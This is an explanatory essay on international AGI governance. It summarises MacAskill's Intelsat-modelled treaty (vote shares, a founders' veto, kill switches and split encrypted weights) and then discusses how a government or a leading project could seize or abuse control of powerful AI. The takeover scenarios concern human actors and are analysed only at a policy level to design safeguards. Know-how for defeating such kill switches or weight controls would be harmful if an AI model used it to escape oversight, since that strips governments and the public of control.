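Allied governments could refuse a president's request without fear of dismissal. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving them a formal share in the most important decisions. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

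Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's members divided power. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant at least some Europeans had to agree. In exchange for this favourable deal, the United States promised to negotiate permanent rules later. Those rules took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40%.

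MacAskill's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules on training, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would depend on ownership, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

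The founders' agreement could matter more than the vote shares. Companies could buy part of the 23% but could not vote. If they bought all of it and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes (67.5%), just over two thirds, and would need allies only to satisfy the founders' rule.

The treaty's rules should also prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

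These measures would make it harder for an American president to take over the project, but they could fail once the weights are decrypted for use. The United States could seize the data centres on its own territory, disable their switches and try to copy the model. If any founding government could use the switches alone, it could blackmail the others.

It is also doubtful that the United States would join. MacAskill argues that joining could help it share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it refused, though he concedes that many such threats are very unlikely today. Intelsat is an imperfect precedent because armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so its members never had to share control of a weapon.

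MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible plan, but he worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would.

### Could a powerful project ignore its rules?

A project whose AI could defeat the army would have little reason to obey a subpoena. Hadshar and Davidson raise this objection themselves and say they have not seen a plan that comes close to answering it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its leaders could then decide whether to give any power back.

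Limits on a merged project should be built in early, while courts, legislators, other companies and allies can still enforce them. Forethought argues that some limits are hard for one leader to remove later. For example, a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Even rules that a determined leader could remove might stop a leader who would not plan a coup but would take power if given an easy opportunity.

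This reply is strongest for limits that prevent the project from gaining an overwhelming advantage. If several companies already have copies of models close to the best, a president who cancels the sharing rule still has to deal with those companies. A promise to consult Congress gives much less protection. Congress could strengthen that promise by funding one training run at a time and refusing to pay for the next until auditors had full access, but this would work only if the project needed public money.

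Officials would have to accept these costs early, while the danger still seemed speculative. If they merged the labs during a crisis, they would have little time to design such rules, which is why MacAskill has drafted treaty terms in advance.

Rules written that early will contain mistakes, so his treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But five years may be too long if AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The United States gave up some of its votes in Intelsat as promised, but communications satellites had never made it powerful enough to ignore everyone else, as superintelligence might.
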